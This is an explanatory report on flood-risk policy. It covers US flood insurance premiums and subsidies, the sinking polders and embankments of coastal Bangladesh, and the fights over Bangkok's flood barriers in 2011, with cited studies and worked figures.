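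The price of a typical policy has since risen to about $1,100 a year, roughly 90% more than five years ago, according to an Associated Press analysis in Claims Journal's *Takeaways From AP Analysis on the Flaws in National Flood Insurance* (2026). ABC News' *Millions who need flood insurance the most don't have it* (2026) reports that the number of policies has fallen by about 500,000 over the same period.

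Price is probably a large part of the reason the number of NFIP policies has fallen, but about half of the fall came before the new pricing. GAO's *Flood Insurance* (October 2026) puts the number at 5.5 million in 2010 and 4.5 million in 2026. GAO says that growth in private insurance offset the decline, but its own figures only partly support this. Private policies were 14% of the total in 2025, or around 730,000, which is fewer than the one million the NFIP lost.

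Dan Charlson of Lake Charles, Louisiana, dropped his policy after the premium rose from roughly $900 to $4,000. He told the Associated Press that he had flooded only once in 50 years. If that is the true frequency, the average flood would have to do at least $200,000 of damage for his claims to cover a $4,000 annual premium. His decision may have been reasonable, but 50 years is a short record for judging rare floods, and people also buy insurance to avoid a loss they couldn't recover from.

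### Does cheap insurance make people careless?

Moral hazard, the usual criticism of the NFIP, can explain only part of the problem because so few people have cover. GAO estimates that only 43% of properties in FEMA's mapped floodplains have flood insurance, and only 2% of those outside. Cheap premiums can't be what keeps the uninsured majority in place. The programme's existence may matter more than its prices. Without it, many buyers might not find the flood insurance they need for a mortgage on a floodplain house. Some would then have to buy elsewhere, and builders would probably put up fewer houses in floodplains.

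For owners who do have insurance, a discount can weaken the reward for making a house safer. Suppose the owner in the example raises the house, which cuts the fair premium from $3,000 to $1,500. The discounted premium still rises to $1,180 and then $1,392, as before, because both amounts are below $1,500. The owner saves nothing until the third year, and then only $143. An owner paying the full price would have saved $1,500 a year from the start.

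FEMA now charges extra for repeated claims. In Cackley's example, the owner of a South Carolina home with a $1,507 premium would pay another $482 a year after a second claim and $964 after a third. This gives owners a reason to prevent small floods, or at least not to claim for them. However, only losses since April 2023 count, so a house that had flooded repeatedly before then started with no claims counted against it.

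A false sense of security is probably a bigger problem than moral hazard, at least among people without insurance. GAO reports that some owners underestimate their risk or wrongly believe that ordinary homeowners' insurance covers floods. FEMA's maps add to this misperception because they generally leave out flooding from heavy rain. GAO counts about 13 million high-risk properties outside the mapped floodplains, where no federal rule requires insurance. When floods killed more than 40 people in eastern Kentucky in 2022, only 18% of the affected buildings were in a mapped high-risk zone, and 2.1% of properties in the area had flood insurance.

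Some people also overestimate how much federal disaster aid they would get after a flood, so they see less need to buy insurance. This misunderstanding looks more like moral hazard. Cheaper insurance might reduce that problem, because these people would at least pay something towards their own losses.

### The case for keeping premiums low

Defenders of the discounts argue that higher premiums won't move poor families off the floodplain, because many can't afford to leave and will drop their insurance instead. GAO shares part of this concern, warning that people who drop their cover will depend more on federal disaster aid. Experts told the Associated Press that places with high flood risk and few policies tend to be poorer.

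Two families in the Kentucky floods illustrate the argument, though they can't show what usually happens. Ronald Conley had no insurance. He lived mostly in a small place that FEMA provided and relied on church groups and donations, and a second flood in 2025 set him back. In September 2026, more than four years after the first flood, he moved back into the same home at the site of the flood. Bryant Matthews had insurance, and the payment cleared his family's mortgage. They were able to move to a nearby town, closer to work and the children's school.

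This is a good argument for helping people like Conley buy insurance, but a weaker one for the present discounts, which depend on the building and its old premium rather than the owner's income. A wealthy owner can get a discount, while a poor owner whose premium has already reached the full price cannot. A poor buyer may also gain nothing if the discount has raised the price of the house.

GAO has recommended that Congress replace the discounts with aid based on income, paid for openly through the federal budget. A richer buyer could not take over the aid along with the house, so it should add less to house prices than the discounts do. FEMA could also raise premiums faster for households that don't qualify. The change would still be politically difficult, because owners above the income limit would lose most of the value of their discounts sooner than they do now.

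In December 2025 Representatives Rob Bresnahan, a Republican, and Eugene Vindman, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create this kind of aid. H.R. 6934, the *National Flood Insurance Program Affordability Act* (2025), would cap an eligible household's premium at 1% of the median income in its area. The income limit for eligibility would be 120% of the area median, according to PolicyRisk's *National Flood Insurance Program Affordability Act*, the same as in FEMA's draft *Means-Tested Assistance Program*. The bill would provide $250 million a year, according to Congress Docket's *To establish a means-tested assistance program for national flood insurance program policyholders*, and the aid would stop each year when the money ran out.

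In an area with a median income of $80,000, the household would pay at most $800. If its full premium were $3,000, it would need $2,200 in aid, and the budget would cover about 114,000 such households. At GAO's median full premium of $1,288, the budget would cover about 512,000. Both numbers are small compared with 4.5 million policies, especially since an income limit of 120% of the median would include more than half of all households in a typical area. The budget is less than a tenth of the $2.7 billion that GAO estimated the discounts would cost in 2023.

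The bill would also leave some moral hazard. If raising a house cut its full premium from $3,000 to $1,500, a household paying $800 would still pay $800. Congress could fix this by offering the household a grant to raise the house, which would cost more at first but reduce the aid needed later.

### Short extensions and private insurers

Congress referred H.R. 6934 to a House committee, and the Associated Press reported in September 2026 that proposals to overhaul the programme, including aid for people on low incomes, had stalled. A broader bill, H.R. 5484, would authorize the NFIP for five years, limit yearly premium increases and invest in reducing flood damage (Simpson, 2026, *National Flood Insurance Program Could Lapse (Again) This Week*). If the limit were low enough, the bill could preserve the discounts for longer.

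Congress keeps the programme going for a few months at a time, and has passed 36 short-term extensions since the end of the 2017 financial year (Hemenway, 2026, *National Flood Insurance Program's Authority to Expire in December*). The latest runs out on 11 December 2026. If Congress misses the deadline, existing policies stay in force until they expire, but the NFIP can't sell new ones.

This happened during the government shutdown of October and November 2025, which lasted 43 days. The programme could still pay claims from the money it had, but the amount it could borrow fell from more than $30 billion to $1 billion during the last two months of the Atlantic hurricane season. The National Association of Realtors, which has an interest in a high estimate, estimates that a lapse can disrupt about 1,300 property sales a day, which would be nearly 56,000 over the shutdown. The possibility of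 so many disrupted sales still gives Congress a strong reason to renew the programme quickly, and arguing about premiums first would delay renewal.

In May 2026, a council that President Trump set up to review FEMA recommended gradually moving policies to private insurers willing to take them. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026) explains the main difficulty. Private companies would choose houses whose premiums cover their risk, and the NFIP, which can't refuse a house because it is risky, would keep the rest. The NFIP would then have fewer customers to pay its debt, and a larger share of them would live in dangerous places.

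The change could also undo the other half of the 1968 bargain, the local rules on floodplain building. Towns enforce these rules partly because their residents would otherwise lose access to federal insurance. If residents could buy private cover whatever their town did, FEMA would have less influence over how the town built. Fees on NFIP policies also help pay for flood maps, and the council made no recommendation on how to replace the lost fees. Robert Gordon, who represents private property insurers, told a Senate committee in 2025 that the industry "could never replace" the NFIP's work on maps, building codes and floodplain management.

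## Bangladesh's coastal embankments: protected land that sinks

River levees and cheap insurance raise risk mainly by changing where people live and how they build, but Bangladesh's coastal embankments have also changed the land itself. Engineers built them around low islands in the 1960s and 1970s so that farmers could grow more rice. Some of that land has since sunk by more than a metre, so the people living on it depend on the embankments more than the first rice farmers did.

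### What the embankments were for

A polder is low land enclosed by an embankment. After severe floods in 1954, 1955 and 1956, Pakistan, which then included Bangladesh, asked the United Nations for advice, and a UN mission recommended large flood control works. Kais and Islam (2023), in *Climate Change, Ecological Modernization, and Disaster Management*, report that the project that followed created 139 polders between 1961 and 1978, with about 5,000 kilometres of embankment. It also included 1,039 drainage sluices, which are gates that let rainwater out at low tide.

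Villagers had lived with embankments for centuries, but the old ones were small and often seasonal, so the tides could still move through the region. The new ones permanently enclosed far larger areas. Planners expected an extra 480,000 tonnes of rice a year, and Kais and Islam report that harvests rose for a few years. The Bangladesh Water Development Board, which runs the system, says in its *Project Completion Report* (2024) that the polders still hold about 1.2 million hectares of farmland. The Board says the original designers wanted to keep out daily tides and salt and paid little attention to storm surges.

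### Why the land sank

*In harm's way* describes how tides of 2 to 3.5 metres carry muddy water as far as 120 kilometres inland twice a day. Before the embankments, high tides spread over the islands, slowed down and dropped some of their silt. The delta's soft soil was always compacting under its own weight, but the new silt made up for it. *In the Balance* (Wallace Auerbach, 2013) puts the supply at up to a centimetre a year. In the Sundarbans, the mangrove forest next to the polders, silt still builds up the ground as fast as the water rises.

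An embankment keeps out silt while the soil behind it continues to compact. Auerbach, Goodbred and colleagues (2015), in *Flood risk of natural and embanked landscapes*, found that islands enclosed in the 1960s had lost 1.0 to 1.5 metres of elevation, while the Sundarbans had stayed comparatively stable. Missing silt probably explains less than half of this loss, since fifty years of deposits at a centimetre a year would have added only half a metre. The researchers also blame faster compaction, the removal of the forest and a larger tidal range. Drained soil shrinks as it dries, and according to *Delta Subsidence*, any peat in it reacts with oxygen and loses mass.

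*Salinization and arsenic contamination of surface water in southwest Bangladesh* notes that the polders remain above average sea level. But the tidal range is 2 to 3.5 metres, so high tide is roughly 1 to 1.75 metres above that average, and many polders are well below it. If an embankment breaks, the tide can flood the land twice a day, even without a storm.

The gap is still growing in at least one place. *Elevation Dynamics Between Polders and the Natural Sundarbans* (Akter, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) compared the forest with an island called Polder 32 over about eight years. Unlike the forest, the polder did not keep up with the rising sea. Its surface rose slightly overall, partly because soil washed off the embankments and settled nearby, but its interior lost height.

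Much of the silt that used to reach the fields now settles in the channels outside. Uddin, Rahman and Salehin measured this process in one river system in *Sustainable management of sedimentation risks in coastal rivers in Southwest Bangladesh*. The tide rises in less time than it falls, and the water stands still for longer at its highest point, which gives the silt time to sink. As the riverbed rises, the water outside no longer falls far enough at low tide for the sluices to drain the fields.

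Monsoon rain then collects inside the polder, so the land can flood even when its embankment is sound. This waterlogging was widespread before any cyclone breached the embankments, and it killed crops and livestock and ruined drinking water. Poor upkeep makes the waterlogging worse. Kais and Islam found that nearly half the sluice gates in Koyra and Shyamnagar, two of the sub-districts they studied, were out of order.

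### Cyclone Aila

Cyclone Aila struck in May 2009 and destroyed more than 700 kilometres of embankment, over a tenth of the system. According to Shelter Projects' *Bangladesh 2009 Cyclone Aila*, the storm displaced around two million people in Bangladesh and India. Most went home and began to recover within a week, but five months later more than 200,000 were still in very basic shelters because their homesteads were under water.

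Tides kept flooding several large islands for up to two years, until workers closed the breaches. Without embankments, the surge would still have flooded these islands, but the land would have been higher and most of the water would probably have drained away after the storm. The flooding lasted so long largely because the land had lost elevation. The flooding also left salt in the soil, which made it hard to grow vegetables and trees, and people in some villages had to travel far for drinkable water.

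The same tides brought back silt, and Auerbach and colleagues found that it had raised the flooded land by tens of centimetres, equal to decades of normal deposits. This restored only part of the lost height but showed how quickly the ground could rise once the water got in. The researchers concluded that controlled breaches might allow the land to recover.

### Rice, shrimp and salt

Some farmers inside the polders now want the salt water that the embankments were meant to keep out. From the 1980s, many turned their rice fields into ponds for shrimp, which became a major export. *System wide channel network analysis reveals hotspots of morphological change* attributes this shift to a decline in fresh water from upstream, which made the soil saltier and worse for rice, and to government policies that made shrimp more profitable.

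Shrimp farmers bring salt water into the polder, which can damage rice on neighbouring plots. Kais and Islam report past confrontations between shrimp and rice farmers, and say the Board has no effective strategy for settling them. Many farmers went back to growing rice alongside shrimp in the early 2000s, as demand for rice rose, but two decades of intensive shrimp farming had left the soil poor.

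Kais and Islam conclude that the embankments have become maladaptive, partly because they hold back the shrimp industry. But 15 of the 27 people they interviewed farmed shrimp, and the rest were officials and other experts. A rice farmer next to a leaking shrimp pond might well think the polder was not keeping out enough salt. The embankments also harmed the Bagdi, a fishing community that had never needed them. Members said that fish declined in the basins inside the polders and that many of them had to find other work.

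### Do embankments cost lives?

New levees were built in 1964 at Char Jabbar, a coastal village, and many people moved in behind them. A cyclone overtopped the levees in November 1970, and about 6,000 people died. This looks like a case of the levee effect, but we can't tell from one village how many of those who died would have lived somewhere just as dangerous without the levees.

Researchers tried a more systematic comparison along the Jamuna, a large river that has had a levee on its west bank since the 1960s but none on much of its east bank. They chose a rural area on each bank and two towns on the west bank, one with stronger defences than the other, and compared death rates in the 2017 flood, when the river reached a record height. The last column of the table gives a rough number of deaths, which is each death rate multiplied by the area's population.

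| Area | Protection | Population | Deaths per 100,000 | Approximate deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural Jamalpur | None | 146,000 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Rural Gaibandha | Levee | 111,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Gaibandha town | Weaker levees | 68,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Sirajganj town | Stronger levee | 160,000 | 2 | 3 |

The better-protected place had the higher death rate in both pairs. Water covered similar shares of the protected and unprotected land (59% and 55%), so the researchers suggested that people behind levees had prepared less. But the comparison is based on only about nine deaths, and three more deaths in rural Jamalpur would have closed the rural gap. The areas also differed in literacy and other ways, and the researchers advised caution.

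The evidence on where people settled is stronger, since it uses decades of census records. Population density rose faster in the protected areas, although migration and a lack of other land may partly explain this. The protected areas also suffered less damage in ordinary years and had more economic growth, which a count of deaths in one extreme flood leaves out.

The death rates have nevertheless become a popular example of maladaptation. *Maladapted* (2022), Schipper's essay for general readers, describes levees built against "cyclones and storm surges" and says disasters have since caused "even more deaths" along the Jamuna. But the Jamuna levee holds back a river, and the study compared places in a single flood, not changes over time. Flood death rates in Bangladesh have fallen substantially.

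Deaths from cyclones have fallen even more, by a factor of 100 according to the World Bank's *Building Coastal Resilience to Protect Lives and Livelihoods in Bangladesh* (2021). Lázár, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Relative importance of climate versus socio-environmental development changes to 2050*, cite a reduction of about 70% in flood-related mortality in high-risk areas, which they credit to cyclone shelters, a community preparedness programme and better disaster management. Shelters and warnings probably saved more lives than the embankments, because the embankments were not originally designed for storm surges. Shelters also work even if the embankment fails or the surrounding fields are left open to the tide.

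### The demand for stronger embankments

Many residents still want better embankments. Sixteen years after Aila, Namisha Khatun, an elderly woman in Koyra, told a reporter for UNB's *Cyclone Aila*, "We don't want relief. We want durable embankments." Her view makes sense on land that the tide would otherwise cover. *Impacts of natural and human drivers on the multi-decadal morphological evolution* describes a lock-in in which leaving the polders as they are risks an irreversible catastrophe if nobody raises the land, but residents and their governments rarely accept removing the embankments.

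Good maintenance can keep embankments effective for a while. Lázár and colleagues simulated conditions in much of the coastal zone to 2050. When embankments kept their full height and strength, most flooding stayed outside the polders except in extreme cyclones. With faster sea level rise and embankments losing 3 centimetres of height a year, flooding spread towards its maximum extent. But they warn that relying on embankments alone could lock the delta into raising them repeatedly as the land sinks and the sea rises.

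The World Bank and the government began upgrading the polders in 2013, in the first phase of a planned programme for the whole coast. They planned to improve 17 polders but dropped seven because land and riverbank protection cost too much. The phase ended in December 2023. *Strengthening Flood Resilience in Coastal Bangladesh*, a report from GFDRR, a disaster fund that works with the World Bank, says the project made more than 720,000 people safer and improved farming by keeping out salt. Its evidence includes watermelon fields covering twice as much land in the improved polders as in others. That comparison may overstate the project's benefits, since officials took economic activity into account when they chose the polders.

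Engineers designed the improved polders for a 25-year storm in the climate they expect in 2050. If the designs meet that standard exactly, the chance of at least one larger storm in 30 years is about 71%. The polders would have far weaker protection than New Orleans has, but much better protection than embankments built only for tides would give.

The first phase cost about $331 million, or $33 million a polder. At that rate, all 139 polders would cost roughly $4.6 billion, nearly double the Board's estimate of $2.4 billion, although the $331 million includes some research and planning that later phases wouldn't need to repeat. Protecting 18 kilometres of riverbank to hold the rivers in place cost nearly twice as much as building or reshaping 409 kilometres of embankment. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *Coastal Embankment Improvement Project* reports that about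 6,300 people were displaced.

Upkeep is a weak point. The World Bank's completion report, *Bangladesh* (2024), rated the project's outcome "moderately satisfactory" and called solid operation and maintenance the foundation of coastal resilience. A former project director told GFDRR that training and stronger local organizations would make the benefits last. But according to the Board's own report, none of the 20 training courses planned within Bangladesh took place, including one on polder management, although three courses abroad did.

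The Board originally expected to upgrade the whole system in 15 to 20 years. The first phase took more than ten years to improve ten polders, and at that pace the other 129 would take more than a century. By September 2024 the Board had renamed the next phase the CLIMATE Project, and its studies and designs had run late. GFDRR still describes the later phases as future work.

### Letting the silt back in

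None of the major works in the Board's report on the first phase would raise the sunken land. The main method for doing that is tidal river management, which works like a planned version of the Aila breaches:

1. Engineers cut the embankment beside a beel, a low basin inside a polder.
2. High tides carry muddy water into the beel, where it slows and drops its silt.
3. The water flows out as the tide falls, and the stronger flow helps to scour silt from the channel outside.
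4. Once the ground is high enough, they close the cut and farming resumes.

Islam, Schot and colleagues (2022), in *Physical controls and a priori estimation of raising land surface elevation*, used models to estimate how much the land would rise in 234 beels. Low beels near the sea had the most potential. Opening the cut only during the monsoon would raise most beels each year by more than three times the rise in sea level relative to the land. That would stop them falling further behind, but recovery could be slow. A beel that gains 3 centimetres a year while the relative sea level rises by 1 would need 50 years to make up a metre. The Aila floods added silt much faster, but they left people's homes under water.

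It is also hard to choose the best sites. Adnan, Talchabhadel and colleagues say in *The potential of Tidal River Management for flood alleviation* that there has been little evidence on where the method would reduce flooding most. *Sediment delivery to sustain the Ganges-Brahmaputra delta under climate change* reports that efforts to bring silt into the polders still face practical problems.

People still need to earn a living while the land is flooded. Many farmers on this coast can grow only one crop a year, in the few months when there is enough fresh water. They would probably lose that crop even if a beel were opened only in the monsoon, though they may be able to use the land in the dry season. Islam, Middelkoop and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing effectiveness of tidal river management in southwest Bangladesh polders*, looked for ways to collect more silt and shorten the flooding,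 which would reduce the loss.

Landowners would get higher and safer fields in return, and farmers elsewhere along the channel could get better drainage without giving up a harvest. But about 56% of households in the area Lázár and colleagues studied have practically no land and depend on farm wages. They would lose those wages while the beel was open, and compensation based on land ownership would leave them out.

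## Bangkok in 2011: barriers that kept the centre dry and the suburbs flooded

When the water reached Bangkok in late 2011, officials were still deciding which districts would flood. Walls, canal gates and sandbags kept the business district dry, while many suburbs outside the barriers stayed under water for about two months. Some suburban residents tore the barriers down. With tidal river management, which floods one basin on purpose, planners can choose the basin and settle terms with its farmers beforehand.

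### Where the water came from

The Chao Phraya River drains about 30% of Thailand and reaches the sea just below Bangkok. From July to September 2011, northern Thailand had 1,156 millimetres of rain, the most since records began in 1901. *Impact of the 2011 Floods, and Flood Management in Thailand* (Poaponsakorn and Meethom, 2013) reports that the flow peaked at 4,686 cubic metres per second at Nakhon Sawan, where the main tributaries meet. The channel can carry 3,500 there and less further downstream, so the river overflowed along the way. The floodwater then moved south across the flat plain at 2 to 3 kilometres a day.

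Officials upstream had already been choosing whom to protect. Tamada's *Conflicts and Politics Associated with the 2011 Thailand Flood* reports that the agriculture minister told officials to hold back water at a large dam in September so that farmers in the central region could finish harvesting their rice. A gate that could have sent more water west also stayed partly closed for a week that month for the sake of farmers there. Holding back the water left less room in the dam for later storms, and the partly closed gate kept more water in the main river, heading for Bangkok. But the electricity authority that runs the two biggest dams said the dams supplied only about 17% of the flow at Nakhon Sawan by late October, so better management would probably have reduced the flood but not prevented it.

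In October the water broke through the barriers around several industrial estates north of the city. The World Bank's *2011 Thailand floods rapid assessment* put damage and losses at 1.43 trillion baht (about US$46.5 billion), roughly 70% of it in manufacturing. The floods killed more than 680 people nationwide.

### How Bangkok kept the water out

A flood in 1983 left the east of Bangkok under water for three months. The city then built the King's Dyke, an embankment that runs from the northern suburbs to the coast and now stands 2.5 metres above sea level. It also planned 77 kilometres of floodwalls along the river and a major canal. Water from the north was supposed to go around the city to the east, through a green belt that would double as a floodway.

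The water did not enter the floodway in 2011. People often blame the houses and roads there, and the government had built the city's main airport on the same flood plain. Tamada suspects the floodway plan would have had problems anyway. The ground near the coast is higher than some of the ground behind it, so pumps would have had to push the water uphill.

Instead, the water collected against the city's northern defences. Officials closed the canal gates that led to the centre, and when water topped the levees, the government hurriedly built new walls from giant sandbags. The wall in the northern district of Don Mueang was part of a 15-kilometre barrier.

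*Economic costs incurred by households in the 2011 Greater Bangkok flood* (Nabangchang, Allaire and colleagues, 2015) is based on interviews with 469 households in Don Mueang and two other badly flooded districts, held in early 2012 and again a year later. The water there had peaked at about two metres deep and stayed for about two months. The table gives averages for households near or below the poverty line and for all other households.

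| | Poor households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the flood | 63,470 baht | 192,256 baht |
| Cost as a share of a year's spending | 60% | 65% |
| House repairs as a share of the house's value | 12% | 6% |
| Compensation from all sources | 21,450 baht | 22,973 baht |

Nearly all the homes in the low-income neighbourhoods had one storey, so most families there could not carry their belongings upstairs. Two people in the surveyed households died because of the flood, both heads of household in poor neighbourhoods.

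The researchers chose equal numbers of low-income and middle-income neighbourhoods, so their survey can't show what share of the flooded population was poor. Marks, in *An Urban Political Ecology of the 2011 Bangkok Floods*, concludes that communities on the urban fringe, particularly slums, had the deepest water for the longest time. Poaponsakorn and Meethom compared flooded and unflooded households across 26 provinces and found clear losses among middle-income and richer households, but no statistically significant effect on poor ones. Their study covers a much wider area than the Bangkok suburbs, and the lack of a significant effect doesn't prove that poor households lost nothing. Still, many of the people outside Bangkok's barriers were middle class.

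### Fights over the barriers

On 30 October, residents of Khlong Sam Wa, in the east of the city, demanded that officials open a floodgate. When negotiations failed, they broke the embankment beside it. Two weeks later, more than 100 people made a 10-metre hole in the Don Mueang barrier, and the authorities sent 300 police to guard it, according to DW's *Thailand floods* (2011). On 23 November, about 1,000 people pulled away sandbags at a road junction in the north. According to a United Nations statement in the Mail & Guardian, 50,000 troops were guarding and maintaining flood barriers across the country.

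Breaking a barrier flooded the people it had protected. *Why Bangkok neighborhood flood barrier was torn down* (The World, 2013) quotes Prasai, a resident who lived behind a dike that people from a flooded area broke. Water poured into the houses within five minutes. Prasai knew that the others had suffered for a long time, but said, "The dike is the only thing that protects us." Another breach sent floodwater into the canal that supplies Bangkok's tap water.

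According to *Contested notions of disaster justice during the 2011 Bangkok floods*, the protesters wanted the city to share the flooding more equally and to give them a say in where the water went and how much compensation people got. Party politics made agreement harder. The national government wanted Bangkok to let some water through, but the city's governor belonged to the opposition and refused.

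Pak Kret, a town of 179,000 people next to Bangkok, avoided most of this conflict. It kept nearly all of its area dry, but about 2,000 households outside its flood banks were flooded for more than a month. None of those residents broke the banks. Tamada credits an experienced mayor, and monks and teachers who got residents to fill sandbags together. The flooded families lived beside the river and were used to high water, and they could still reach nearby shops by boat or wooden bridge. Those conditions would have been hard to reproduce in a suburb that had not flooded since 1995.

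### Where the displaced water goes

Imagine a flat plain of 100 square kilometres under one metre of water, which drains away at 5 million cubic metres a day. The plain holds 100 million cubic metres, so the flood lasts 20 days. Now suppose that a wall had kept the water out of a fifth of the plain. The same water would have to fit on the other 80 square kilometres:

depth outside = 1 metre × 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25 metres

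If the wall also cuts off half the drainage, the flood lasts 40 days. In Bangkok, the longer flooding was probably a bigger problem than the extra depth, because the flooded plain was much larger than the protected centre, and the centre lay between the plain and the sea.

The head of the national irrigation department argued that the city should take some of the water through its own canals and tunnels. In 2009 Bangkok had seven drainage tunnels with a combined capacity of about 155 cubic metres per second. At one point in October 2011, the river upstream was carrying 1,500 cubic metres per second more than officials could control. At full capacity, the tunnels could have carried about a tenth of that excess, enough over two months to remove a metre of water from about 800 square kilometres. The real gain would have been smaller, because the city also needed the tunnels for rain, and its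 main tunnel system empties into the same swollen river. Opening the city could therefore have shortened the flood in some suburbs but not prevented it.

Coastal walls can also raise the tide along other shores. A low, marshy shore gives the tide room to spread out and slows it by friction, but a wall removes that room and reflects the tide back.

In *Economic evaluation of sea-level rise adaptation strongly influenced by hydrodynamic feedbacks*, Hummel, Griffin and colleagues (2021) modelled this in San Francisco Bay. They divided the shore into 30 stretches and put an imaginary wall, too high for water to overtop, along one stretch at a time. They repeated this with the sea 50, 100, 150 and 200 centimetres higher than in 2010. For each combination, they calculated how deep the water would be at a very high tide and how much damage it would do to existing buildings.

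Walling off the Santa Clara Valley, around San Jose, did the most harm to other places. With two metres of sea level rise, that wall caused $723 million of extra damage elsewhere in a single flood and exposed up to 5,900 more people to flooding. But most walls prevented more damage than they caused. Although a wall along the densely built shore around Belmont and Redwood City harmed other parts of the South Bay, its net benefit to the whole region was more than $1 billion at every sea level.

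With two metres of sea level rise, a wall on the Napa–Sonoma shore, by contrast, increased total damage around the bay by $293 million, and one on the Mowry stretch by $194 million. Both are wide, low areas that can store a lot of water and have relatively few buildings to protect.

A wall can also help neighbouring places for a while. At 50 centimetres of sea level rise, water reaches Foster City through a channel in the next stretch of shore, so a wall along that stretch keeps Foster City dry. At 150 centimetres, the sea comes over Foster City's own levee, and the neighbour's wall makes the flooding worse. Any agreement about which place compensates the other would have to change as the sea rose.

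These results matter for Highway 37, which runs along the Napa–Sonoma shore. Raising it on a levee would cost $650 million, but the levee would act as a wall. A causeway that let the tide pass underneath would cost $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion. At $293 million a flood, it would take about six floods to cover the extra cost of the causeway. The $293 million figure applies only after two metres of sea level rise, and the likely range by 2100 is 30 to 104 centimetres. Damage to buildings alone is therefore a weak reason to build the causeway in the near future, though the model leaves out roads, farms and the value of the marshes.

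### House prices on both sides of a levee

House sales provide a different kind of evidence because they reflect what people will pay to live on either side of a real levee. Bradt and Aldy (2023), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, studied levees that the US Army Corps of Engineers had built since 1990. For homes that sold both before and after a levee went up, they compared the change in price with that of homes the levee did not affect.

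Levees raised home prices by an average of 2.8% in the areas they protected and lowered them by as much as 1.1% in nearby places where they increased the risk. In total, protected homes gained $862 million in value and the others lost $631 million, or about 73 cents for each dollar gained.

These figures depend on buyers knowing about the risk. Bradt and Aldy found some signs that people learn what a levee does from recent floods, so prices may understate the effects in places that have not flooded lately. House prices also leave out most of a levee's value to businesses. But spillovers this large still matter, especially since most of the projects with available figures cost more than the benefits the researchers could measure.

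Local governments have less reason to worry about the losses. About 30% of the projects increased the risk in a county they did not protect. A county that helps pay for a levee benefits from higher property values and the taxes on them, while the neighbouring county gets more floodwater and collects less tax.

### The case for protecting the centre first

Bangkok's barriers may well have prevented more damage than they caused, for the same reason as the wall around Redwood City. Poaponsakorn and Meethom think losses would have been "astronomical" if officials had not diverted the water, because the city's drains and canals were designed to carry rain, not river floods. People elsewhere also relied on services in the centre.

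Some arguments for saving the centre were more about reputation. Places Journal's *Your Sea Wall Won't Save You* reports one argument that a flood there would make foreigners "lose confidence in us". Supalak Ganjanakhundee, a Thai journalist, replied that the country's most important factories and rice fields were outside the walls and had already flooded. Manufacturing suffered by far the largest share of the losses, which supports that description of the economy. But the damage outside the walls was not a reason to flood the centre too.

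Adding up damage in money makes the choice of which area to protect look more objective than it is. In the Bangkok survey, the flood cost the average better-off household three times as much as the average poor household, although both lost a similar share of a year's spending. A wall that protected 1,000 better-off households would therefore save about 192 million baht, while one that protected 1,000 poor households would save about 63 million. A planner who compared only those totals would choose the richer area.

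The Corps faces this problem because its flood projects are supposed to have benefits greater than their costs, and recent federal policy favours projects with at least $2.50 of benefits for each dollar spent. Expensive houses make that target easier to reach. But Bradt and Aldy found that, relative to income, lower-income households gained the most from American levees and also lost the most where levees increased the risk. After construction, white and Asian households seemed more likely to move into protected areas, and Black households more likely to move into areas where the risk had increased.

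Equity weights are one way to correct the bias. A simple version multiplies each loss by a number that is larger for households with less to spend:

weighted loss = loss × (average household spending ÷ this household's spending)

Average yearly spending in the Bangkok survey was about 261,000 baht. With these weights, the average loss is 157,000 baht for a poor household and 170,000 baht for a better-off one, so the gap nearly disappears. Choosing the weights is an ethical judgement, and stronger weights would make the poor households' loss the larger one. Leaving them out is also an ethical judgement, because it treats a baht as equally important to everyone.

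Weighting property damage still leaves deaths out of the total. Nabangchang and colleagues calculate that putting a standard monetary value on the two deaths in their survey would roughly double the total losses of all 469 households.

The effect on people can also differ from the effect on financial losses. Leaving the Napa–Sonoma shore open would reduce damage around San Francisco Bay once the sea had risen far enough. At 50 centimetres of sea level rise, it would flood 500 people and spare 570 elsewhere. About 305 of those flooded would be people of colour, compared with about 171 of those spared.

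### Compensation and planned flooding

A project passes a benefit-cost test if the winners gain more than the losers lose, even if nobody compensates the losers. After the Bangkok flood, the government offered only 5,000 baht (about US$163) in compensation to each flooded household. For the 2.91 million households eligible by early 2012, that would total about 14.6 billion baht, or 1% of the country's losses. Only about half of those households had received the money by 11 February. In Don Mueang, 4,713 of 36,456 flooded families had been paid by 12 December 2011, according to Coconuts' *Don Muang should be dry in 3-5 days*.

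Households could also claim up to 20,000 baht to repair a damaged home or 30,000 to rebuild a destroyed one. Inspectors awarded different amounts to neighbours, and in July 2012 about 1,000 people blocked a highway to demand a flat 20,000. By that December the national government had given the city 3.1 billion baht for compensation. In the three districts Nabangchang and colleagues studied, the median household lost about 95,000 baht and received 25,000 from all sources. The 5,000 baht payment was the same for everyone, so people got nothing extra if a barrier had made their flood deeper or longer.

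The United States has a floodway where the government settled many of the terms in advance. In May 2011 the Army Corps of Engineers blew open a levee at Birds Point, Missouri, and let the Mississippi flood about 130,000 acres, mostly farmland, to lower the river at Cairo, Illinois. Congress had authorized the floodway in 1928, and the government had bought rights to flood the land. Missouri still sued to stop the breach and lost. People in the floodway lost their homes, and the old payments to landowners did little for people renting there in 2011.

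After the 2011 floods, Thailand's government tried to plan for deliberate flooding. In June 2012 it approved storage basins covering 2.1 million rai (about 3,360 square kilometres). If the basins started empty and filled to a depth of one metre, they could hold about 26 days of the excess flow that reached Bangkok in October 2011. But by the end of 2012 the government had not decided how much to pay the people whose land it would flood. The economist Apichat Sathitniramai warned that residents without a guarantee would probably destroy the sandbags.

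The finance minister had suggested paying farmers a total of up to 7 billion baht a year to leave their fields fallow from August to October, so the fields could store floodwater. The World Bank estimated that rain as heavy as that of 2011 had a 1-in-250 chance of falling in any year. If losses as large as those of 2011 are equally rare, they average about 5.7 billion baht a year. Even if the scheme completely prevented such floods, it would also have to reduce smaller floods to justify its full cost.

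Meanwhile, towns upstream started building walls like Bangkok's. Nakhon Sawan budgeted 1.1 billion baht for 20 kilometres of floodwall. One researcher predicted that stronger canal banks around Bangkok and two neighbouring provinces would raise flood levels by 60 centimetres in parts of the provinces beyond them. In *Splintering disaster*, Marks and Elinof (2020) argue that the flood works built after 2011 redistributed the risk instead of removing it.

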